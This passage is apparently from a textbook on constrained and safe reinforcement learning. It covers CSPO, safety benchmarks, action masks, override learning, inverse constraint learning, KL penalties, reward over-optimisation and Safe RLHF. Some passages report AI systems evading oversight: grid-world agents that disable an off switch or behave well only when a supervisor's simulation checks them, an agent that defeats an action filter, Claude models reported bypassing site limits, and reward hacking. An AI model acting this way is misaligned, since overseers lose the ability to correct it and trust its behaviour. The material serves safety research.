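A method can also limit the harm from violations by ending them quickly. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) to do this. It is a Lagrangian version of PPO with an extra correction that applies only when the policy is over the limit.

The size of the correction depends on how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Suppose the cost is g above the limit and its gradient with respect to the parameters is ∇g. If the cost were linear, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g/‖∇g‖. Where the gradient is steep, a short step is enough, and a large correction would overshoot. CSPO therefore uses a total weight on the cost gradient of

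λ + αg/‖∇g‖²,

where λ is the ordinary multiplier and α, between 0 and 1, controls how aggressively the method corrects violations. With g = 10 and α = 0.3, the extra weight is 0.75 if the gradient has length 2, but only 0.12 if it has length 5.

Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Over the last 100 epochs (rounds of training), CSPO's average cost was within the limit on every task. On the four navigation tasks, it also earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, it earned 2,008, less than the 2,871 that FOCOPS, a related method, earned within the limit.

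The researchers also recorded how long each violation lasted, but only for CSPO and five other methods that use multipliers or similar updates. The table gives the average number of epochs before the policy was safe again, followed by the number of violations. APPO is the Lagrangian method with a quadratic penalty.

| Method | PointGoal: epochs to recover | Violations | HalfCheetah: epochs to recover | Violations |
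|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3.1 | 66 | 8.2 | 40 |
| APPO | 4.1 | 116 | 3.2 | 84 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.5 | 144 | 9.3 | 118 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 7.1 | 112 | 26.3 | 110 |
| CUP | 9.3 | 98 | 30.5 | 90 |
| FOCOPS | 21.5 | 215 | 35.7 | 117 |

CSPO recovered much faster than standard Lagrangian PPO on all nine tasks, although APPO was faster than CSPO on three of them. CSPO tended to recover more slowly where the cost gradient was steep, as expected, because it makes smaller corrections there. On HalfCheetah, for example, it took 7.5 epochs to recover in steep regions and 4.2 in flat ones.

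These figures count violations without measuring their size, so a cost of 25.1 counts as much as a cost of 100. A method whose average cost is close to the limit will often cross it through random variation alone. CSPO's average cost on PointGoal was 23.7, which leaves little room for such variation. The figures also leave out the first 30 per cent of training, when the agent has learned least about what is dangerous, so they are better evidence about recovery later in training than about safety from the start.

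### How much depends on the implementation

The same algorithm can perform very differently in two studies. On PointGoal, Lagrangian PPO earned a reward of 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' experiments but 21.8 in Belouadah and colleagues'. On HalfCheetah, it earned more in the first study (3,034) than in the second (1,841). Both teams used Safety Gymnasium and five seeds, so differences in code, settings or training length probably account for much of the gap. Random variation may also matter, because five seeds leave wide margins of error. For example, C-TRPO's cost regret on a hopping task was 1,056, with a confidence interval from about 250 to 2,070.

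Tuning can also favour a new method. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They also tried a rule that adapts α to the size of the violation and needs no tuning for each task. It controlled costs about as well as a well-tuned fixed value but did not consistently earn more reward. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that their results don't show the best any of them can do.

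The benchmark in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is meant to make comparisons fairer. It builds every algorithm on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure, so that differences in the results come mainly from the safety component. It includes CPO, PCPO, two Lagrangian methods and a version of TRPO with the logarithmic barrier from *IPO*.

The benchmark also includes two methods that correct individual actions. One of them, called a safety layer, learns a linear model of how an action affects the next cost. It then replaces any action that the model predicts to be unsafe with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe:

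minimise ½‖a − a_ref‖² subject to gᵀa + c ≤ d,

where a_ref is the policy's choice, c is the current cost, g is the learned effect of the action, and d is here a limit for each step. Suppose the action is a speed, the current cost is 0, and the model predicts that the next cost will be half the speed. With a limit of 0.3, the layer reduces a speed of 0.8 to 0.6. The other method, an unrolling safety layer, moves the action by gradient steps towards lower predicted long-term cost.

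This design lets researchers compare methods that change the agent's actions with methods that use constraints or penalties under the same conditions. However, a safety layer is weaker than a shield because it relies on a model learned from data, so it may let dangerous actions through early in training. GUARD excludes methods that need an explicit model of the dynamics, including classical shields.

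None of these four benchmark comparisons includes a shield, a termination rule or a budget variable. Most of the evidence for those approaches comes from the researchers who proposed them, including the tests in which Sauté kept nearly every episode within budget but still violated limits while learning. All four comparisons were also run in simulation. A simulator may omit a real robot's wear, delays and sensor faults, so a method that stays just within its limit in simulation may exceed it on hardware.

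### Learning without any violations

OpenAI illustrates the goal of safe exploration with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The agents in these benchmarks cannot do this, because they learn about danger mostly from the costs they incur. Ray and colleagues also point out that when a standard method discards old data after each update, the agent has to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them. They consider methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment more promising.

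In theory, an agent can keep every policy within a limit on expected cost if it starts with enough knowledge. Suppose the delivery robot starts with the information that the road is safe but with none about how often the shortcut leads to a bump. In the worst case, every shortcut trip leads to one, so the robot can take the shortcut on at most 2 per cent of trips and be sure of staying within the limit. As it gains experience, it can calculate an upper bound on the probability of a bump and use the shortcut more often.

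After n shortcut trips, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound. With 99 per cent confidence, the true probability is at most the observed share of bumps plus √(log(100)/(2n)). If the robot bumps into someone on exactly a tenth of its shortcut trips, its options are as follows:

| Shortcut trips so far | Upper bound on bump probability | Largest safe p | Expected return |
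|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 6.08 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.079 | 6.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 6.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.115 | 0.174 | 6.69 |

The robot never has to exceed its limit, but it learns slowly. If it keeps p at 0.02, it needs about 5,000 trips in total to make 100 shortcut trips. It also bumps into about ten people in that time without violating the limit, which applies to expected cost and allows an average of one bump in fifty trips.

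The method works because the robot knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit, and can use the margin to explore. If the limit were zero, the robot could never try the shortcut, however harmless it might be. If the road's risk were also unknown, even the first trip could break the limit. Safe exploration is harder still in longer tasks, because the agent must also allow for uncertainty about where each action leads.

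C-TRPO's guarantee also requires a safe starting policy, but it assumes exact costs instead of using the statistical bound. In the experiments, the algorithm had to estimate the costs, and cost regret was above zero on every task. Milosevic and colleagues observed that regret grew more slowly later in training in most environments. They suggest, but have not proved, that C-TRPO may achieve sublinear regret, meaning that the average excess per iteration would shrink towards zero as training continues.

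Even a proven regret bound would not guarantee zero violations. If total regret grew as 10√K over K iterations, for example, it would rise from 100 after 100 iterations to 1,000 after 10,000, while the average excess per iteration would fall from 1 to 0.1. Much of the harm could also come in the first few iterations. A designer who cannot accept these violations needs to give the agent some knowledge of the danger before training begins, such as a safe starting policy or a model of which actions could cause harm.

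## What happens when the rule is wrong or incomplete

The knowledge a designer supplies before training and the cost function can both be wrong. Shields, limits and penalties all enforce their rule, mistakes included. They differ in how the agent treats harms that the rule omits or undercounts, and in how far the agent still follows the rule once enforcement stops.

### A cost that leaves out people

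Suppose the delivery robot gains a third route, through a showroom full of vases. On this route it earns 11 per trip and never hits anyone, but it breaks a vase on one trip in ten. As before, the yard earns 10 per trip, and the robot bumps into someone there on one trip in ten, while the road earns 6. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to each broken vase but forgets to assign one to hitting people.

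| Design | Routes taken | Return before fines | Vases broken per 100 trips | People hit per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always the showroom | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Shield that blocks any risk to vases | Always the yard | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Limit of 0.02 vases per trip | Showroom one trip in five, otherwise the yard | 10.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fine of 50 per vase | Always the yard | 10 | 0 | 10 |

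The robot hit nobody until the designer added the rule. Each design protects the vases as intended but sends the robot into the yard, where it can hit people, because that is now the best route the rule does not discourage. The limit leads to slightly fewer injuries only because it enforces the wrong rule less strictly. A larger penalty would not help, because the penalty does not apply in the yard.

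The designs differ more when the cost includes harm to people but sets it too low. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any collision, whether with a vase or a person, and customers start paying 12 for deliveries through the yard. With a limit of 0.02 collisions per trip, the robot can take a risky route on one trip in five. The yard earns 6 more than the road and the showroom only 5 more, so the robot takes all its risky trips through the yard. An auditor who checks the total will find that the robot meets its limit, although every collision is with a person.

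After the price rise in the earlier example, a fine of 50 no longer deters the robot, so it goes through the yard on every trip and hits ten people per hundred trips instead of two. A shield that blocks every risk of collision keeps the robot on the road. The shield requires a complete list of unsafe events, but not an estimate of how bad each one is.

Separate limits for vases and people would stop the robot from using the allowance for one on the other. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues recommend costs that equal 1 when the agent breaks a particular rule and 0 otherwise, which makes each limit easier to interpret and choose. They argue that hand-built rewards scale badly with the number of requirements. Their approach reduces the risk of choosing a bad limit, but the designer still has to think of every rule.

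A correct cost can also fail if the agent estimates it badly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimates of future cost as a key cause of violations during training. An agent that looks for low-cost actions tends to choose those whose cost it has underestimated. If two actions both cost 1 and the agent estimates 0.5 and 1.5, it picks the first and expects half the true cost. The paper's method records risky regions and adds a cost for returning to them. In experiments, it greatly reduced violations, with rewards comparable to those of other methods.

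### Taking the mask away

A policy trained inside a wrapper, such as a mask or a filter, may not learn the rule the wrapper enforces. Suppose the delivery robot has only its two original routes and starts with p = 0.5. A mask blocks the shortcut throughout training, so the robot never tries it and the parameter θ never changes. If the operator then removes the mask, the robot takes the shortcut on half its trips and exceeds its limit of 0.02 bumps per trip.

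*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) measured what happens when a mask is removed after training. In a simple strategy game, the mask stopped the agent from giving orders to units that did not exist or that it did not control. With the mask, the agents earned a reward of 40 on every map. Without it, the same agents earned 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they selected an invalid unit about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 steps. During training, the mask had set the gradient for each blocked choice to zero, so the network had received no direct signal to avoid it.

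An agent can learn the rule from penalties for invalid actions, but in this game the penalties often kept it from learning anything else. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, no penalty that Huang and Ontañón tried gave an average return above 1.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain one reason why training without a mask is difficult. In the survival game Craftax, an agent can descend only at a staircase. Early in training it has not reached one, so every update makes descending less likely. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the action also becomes less likely at staircases the agent has not found yet. Its probability there fell from about 0.02 to below 0.0001. A penalty can cause the same problem if it makes the agent avoid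 an action where it is needed.

Zabounidis and colleagues therefore keep the mask during training but add a term to the loss that trains the network to predict which actions the mask allows. After training, the network's predictions replace the mask. The table gives the returns in Craftax for their largest architecture.

| Training | Return with the true mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 43.9 |
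| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and learned predictions | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The added term gives more weight to errors that would change the policy most. With a standard loss without this weighting, the return without the true mask was only 21.2. The method needs accurate mask labels during training, and Zabounidis and colleagues tested it only with discrete actions and symbolic observations. It also does not remove the agent's preference for blocked actions, so the network's learned copy of the mask still has to filter the policy's choices.

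### How learning algorithms respond to an override

A supervisor can also let the agent request any action and override the dangerous ones. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what agents learn under these overrides. It adds to the MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s). Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before allowing it to act.

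Three of the four algorithms compared estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the executed action towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. They differ in which next action a′ they assume. The fourth, evolution strategies, tries variations of the whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Next action assumed | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
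|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One that the policy would request | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually happens, after any override | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None | Yes | No |

The last two columns come from small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes many later actions random.

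Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore overrides because overrides never enter their estimates of future reward. If the supervisor replaces a requested action, the algorithm updates its estimate for the executed action and leaves the estimate for the requested one unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms learn the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. The proof assumes that the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

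Empirical Sarsa includes future overrides in its estimates, so it learns to avoid states where they will reduce its reward. But it ignores an override of the current action, so it keeps requesting forbidden actions once it is in such a state. Evolution strategies respond to anything that affects total reward, including policy changes that prevent the supervisor from intervening.

Another experiment separates these responses. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and the reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both. In the real task, doing the task as intended earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In the simulation, they earn 0 and 1. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

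Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited it for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies learned to do the task properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task, for a reward of 3. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

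But an agent that ignores overrides doesn't learn the rule behind them. If the supervisor leaves, a Q-learning agent will carry out the actions the supervisor used to block. Ignoring changes to its actions is also harmful when the agent should avoid those changes, as with the whisky. Designers can sometimes choose how the agent responds by changing what they record. If they record the requested action instead of the executed one, the override becomes part of the environment's transitions, and Q-learning adapts to it. This works only if the override depends on the policy's choice in the current state, which rules out the supervisor who runs a simulation.

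If a filter overrides the agent's actions, a policy gradient method that credits the requested actions with all the reward that follows should adapt to the override. This can undermine a filter that has weaknesses. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

### Learning the rule from demonstrations

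Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the rule from demonstrations by experts who already follow it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm finds the best policy under its current constraints, compares it with the demonstrations, and adds a constraint where the policy does something the experts avoid. It repeats this until the policy matches the demonstrations.

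In a common version for deterministic environments, experts choose each permitted course of action with probability proportional to e^(return). Suppose an expert always sends the robot by road, when the showroom earns 11, the yard 10 and the road 6. If all three were allowed, the probability of choosing the road would be

e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹⁰ + e¹¹) ≈ 0.005.

Banning the showroom raises this probability to 0.018, and banning the yard as well raises it to 1. The algorithm therefore bans both, recovering the rule about people that the designer forgot.

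However, a method that infers a ban from an expert's trips does not learn the reason for it. The expert may have avoided the yard because of the people in it, its uneven ground or a dispute with its owner. These explanations fit the same trips but imply different behaviour if the people move to the road. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. Banning everything the expert did not do would also fit the data, so many methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

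Preferring few constraints can also make the algorithm miss a real one, because demonstrations reveal a constraint most clearly when the expert gives up reward to follow it. If the yard earned only 1, the expert would have little reason to go there anyway. With the showroom banned, the probability of choosing the road would already be 0.993, so a ban on the yard would add almost nothing and the algorithm might leave it out. If customers later started paying 12 for yard deliveries, the learned rule would let the robot in.

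Most methods also assume the reward is known, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Inferring the reward when the constraint is known is also hard. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that demonstrations reveal less about the reward when the safety limit is binding. If the original delivery robot takes the yard on exactly one trip in five because of its limit, an observer can infer that the yard earns more than the road, but not whether it earns 7 or 70.

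A constraint and a penalty learned from the same behavior can lead to different choices in a new environment. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short path has a reward of 10 and a longer one has a reward of 9, but the expert takes the longer one. A constraint forbidding the short path explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the short path's value to 8.5. If the longer path's reward then falls to 8, an agent with the constraint still takes it, while an agent with the penalty switches to the short path. The constraint gives the right choice if the expert was following an absolute rule, and the penalty does if the expert was weighing a drawback worth 1.5 against the reward.

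### How well learned rules work

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, which avoids having to choose between explanations. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns Q-values and has an entropy bonus. One network estimates the probability φ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The agent learns mainly from the task reward where φ is high, and mainly from a penalty of log φ where φ is low (about −2.3 when φ is 0.1). SafeQIL also discourages value estimates in unfamiliar states from exceeding an estimate based on a similar demonstrated state.

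The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety Gymnasium tasks. In each demonstration, a person steered the robot by keyboard and incurred no safety cost. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC, no safety rule | Human |
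|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| PointCircle | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| CarButton | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| CarPush | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30 to 93 per cent compared with SAC, but its cost stayed well above the human's, which was zero. Its reward was also lower than the human's on three tasks, and negative on the two car tasks. In Milosevic and colleagues' tests of PointGoal, C-TRPO, which observes the true cost, achieved a reward of 20.9 with a cost of 29.6. The experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that learning without observing the cost is a serious disadvantage.

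The results varied widely between the three random seeds. On CarButton, SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73, larger than its mean. In another test on PointGoal, removing the term that restrains value estimates lowered the average cost from 34 to 29, but it also increased the variation between seeds and slightly reduced the reward.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, almost every method performed worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's style changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets paired similar situations with conflicting actions. If so, methods that infer a single rule need experts who act consistently as well as safely.

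People can also judge the agent's own behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels short segments as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm infers a cost for each step. An unsafe label does not show which step caused the problem, so the training loss treats every step in that segment as unsafe. Harmless steps usually appear in safe segments too, and those labels can correct the mistake, while truly unsafe steps appear only in unsafe segments. The method therefore tends to be cautious, and in theory any policy that is safe under the inferred cost is also safe under the evaluator's. An evaluator who sees a robot hit someone can label that unsafe even if no written rule forbids it, but only after it has happened.

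### Combining outside limits with training

A designer can restrict an agent from outside and also train it to respect the restriction. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most of these cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic responded with both approaches. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes tighter limits on internet access and changes to training environments that had rewarded workarounds.

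A filter could replace each of the delivery robot's requests for the yard with the road, and the designer could subtract 1 from the reward each time. Requesting the yard would then earn 5 and requesting the road 6, so the robot would learn to request the road and would probably keep doing so if the filter failed. This works only if the algorithm attributes the reward to the requested action rather than the executed one, because otherwise the penalty would count against the road. The robot must also be unable to switch the filter off, because with the filter off a yard trip would earn 10 with no penalty.

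Training can preserve a rule after the wrapper is removed, but it cannot correct the rule if the training and the wrapper use the same information. Zabounidis and colleagues' network learns from the mask's own labels, so if the mask protected only vases, the network would too. To serve as a second safeguard, training needs another source of information, such as demonstrations by someone who avoids the yard because there are people in it.

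## The same choice in training language models

A robot can detect most bumps with a sensor, but whether text is harmful depends on its meaning. Developers of language models therefore usually use another model, trained on human opinions, to assess harm. They still have to choose between changing the decision process, stating a limit and adding a penalty, but whichever they choose, that model's errors carry over to the safety rule.

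### Writing as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the MDP, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The language model is the policy, and an episode is one reply.

The reward often comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. In the usual formula, people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))), where R_A and R_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies. A reply that scores 2 points higher should win about 88 per cent of comparisons. The reward model normally scores only the finished reply.

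Robot designers often struggle to model what an action will do. In text generation, the transitions are known exactly, at least until the model uses a tool or waits for a user to answer. A shield for text would therefore need no model of the dynamics, but nobody can write the list of harmful texts it would need.

### A penalty for leaving the starting point

The best-known penalty in RLHF does not mention harm. It penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The objective is

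E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π_θ the model in training, π_ref the reference model and β the penalty weight. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually give the score at the end of the reply and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. Each token then has a penalty of about

β log(π_θ(token)/π_ref(token)).

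If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.4, the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 0.14. The penalty is part of the reward, but it depends on the current policy, so it is not a fixed reward in the MDP.

A trust region also limits KL divergence, but it measures the divergence from the latest policy, which changes with every update. When the delivery robot followed TRPO's updates from p = 0.1 to p = 0.255, each of the three steps had a KL divergence of about 0.01, but the divergence between the first and last policies was 0.098, almost ten times as much. A trust region doesn't limit this larger divergence, whereas a penalty with the first policy as its fixed reference would apply to it.

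Many training methods keep the next policy close to both the reference model and the latest policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these two restrictions increasingly conflict, because training moves the latest policy away from the reference model and the overlap between the allowed regions shrinks. Its method replaces the fixed reference with a blend of the reference model and the latest policy. In a test of helpfulness judged by another language model, replies from PPO with the method's two penalties beat the starting model's replies 88 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for standard PPO.

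Staying close to a reference model is safe only if the reference model is safe. Researchers at Peking University tested the language model Alpaca-7B on prompts, many of them about dangerous subjects, and 53 per cent of its replies were harmful. A model with zero KL divergence from Alpaca-7B would be just as harmful.

The penalty also restrains good and bad changes alike. With exact optimisation, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering but false answer 1 per cent of the time and an honest answer the rest of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the false answer 5 points higher. Training raises the false answer's probability to 2.7 per cent with β = 5 and to 60 per cent with β = 1. The numbers would be the same if the reward model were right and the rare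 answer really were better, so a larger β limits real improvements as much as it limits the effect of the reward model's errors.

### When closeness does not stop over-optimisation

A policy that exploits errors in its reward model can keep gaining score while its replies get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. To measure this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

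R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy model's size and data. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4. By about 55 it has fallen back to where it started, although the proxy score may still be rising.

In that study, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the reference model but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore gave no visible advantage over stopping training at the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

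The safe distance depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Their model treats the choice of a reply as picking the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and choosing it requires a KL divergence of about log N. But M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so they cannot help the model find anything better than the best of those.

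Because of the logarithm, extra data gives surprisingly weak protection. Even if every reply in the data were relevant to every prompt, raising M from a thousand to a million would lift the theoretical ceiling by only 38 per cent and justify increasing K by about 7. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. In their experiments, as in the 2022 study, the "true" reward was the score of a larger model, which may also make mistakes.

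A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores without being any more useful than the starting model. The table shows why a small KL limit does not help, assuming that a policy shifts a small share of its replies to ones whose error is above t.

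| Chance of an error above t | t | Share of replies shifted | KL divergence | Average error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 10 |

If the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can reach ever larger errors with almost no extra divergence. If the tail is light, large errors are so rare that reaching them requires a large change in the policy. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so this failure is more of a concern for future reward sources than for current ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, and proves that this keeps the score bounded for a wide class of error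 distributions.

Researchers disagree about how useful the KL penalty is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says it significantly reduces reward hacking but restricts what the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty doesn't fix the underlying problem, because a policy confined to a smaller region still maximises the same flawed reward. It recommends correcting the reward instead, and cites large training runs that worked without a KL penalty. One of those runs used rule-based rewards, which can check an answer directly and so leave fewer errors to exploit.

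The path the policy takes during training also seems to matter, not only how far it moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy. In theory, k such stages with weight β have the same optimum as one stage with weight β/k. The proxy scores were indeed similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements, which a rule about total distance cannot explain.

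### Safe RLHF

A developer who wants a rule about harm has to measure harm separately from helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to do this with a constrained MDP. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed answer to the question of how to become a serial killer ranks higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness than a refusal.

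The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model, whose score C is positive for replies it classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as safe. The labels fix the zero point because they train the model to estimate the probability that a reply is harmful as 1/(1 + e^(−C)). With the rankings alone, the cost model could compare replies, but its scores would not determine where the limit should be.

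Dai and colleagues first wrote the rule as C ≤ 0 for every reply. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they relaxed it to a limit on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. They trained the model with PPO and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier according to the average cost.

Unlike the bump counts in robotics, costs here can be negative, so under the relaxed constraint very safe replies to harmless questions can offset dangerous ones. Suppose nine replies each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so with d = 0 the model meets its limit even though one reply in ten is almost certainly harmful. A developer could prevent this by setting negative costs to zero before averaging, but the model would then meet the limit of zero only if no reply had a positive cost, which restores the original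 strict rule.

The researchers ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, and from the second round on they added prompts that had drawn harmful replies from earlier versions. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Some of this improvement may come from the extra prompts and labels rather than from the constraint.

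Safe RLHF also compared its multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier.

A fixed weight can still work in theory, because the KL penalty curves the objective, as an entropy bonus does, so each weight has a single best policy. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to half its prompts, the harmful answer scores 4 points more for helpfulness, and β is 1. A penalty of 7.89 per harmful answer then gives 2 per cent harmful answers. But the developer has to know the 4-point difference to choose that penalty. If the difference is 6 points, the same penalty gives 13 per cent harmful answers, while a multiplier would rise to 9.89 and keep the rate at 2 per cent.

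Ramirez and colleagues warn that a fixed weight can relax a requirement without anyone noticing. This applies to language models too. A model that should never give an unsafe reply may give a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers.

### Constrained alignment after 2023

Much of the later work keeps the two learned models and changes the constraint or the algorithm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It divides the combined update by 1 + λ, so the updates do not get larger as the multiplier λ rises. When λ is 9, for example, helpfulness has a weight of 0.1 and harm has a weight of 0.9.

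*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several changes to the constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence despite sampling error. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a model that gives a few terrible replies is less likely to meet the constraint just because its average is good. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it generates text.

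Other researchers have addressed the problem that the last policy from Lagrangian training may not be fit to deploy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds an "optimistic" step, which anticipates the next change, to the policy and multiplier updates, so that the last policy provably converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead returns to a fixed penalty.

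*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, an algorithm that maximises one goal while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. Its updates have an explicit formula, and it works on models with several billion parameters. A developer could use it for humour or brevity as well as harmlessness.

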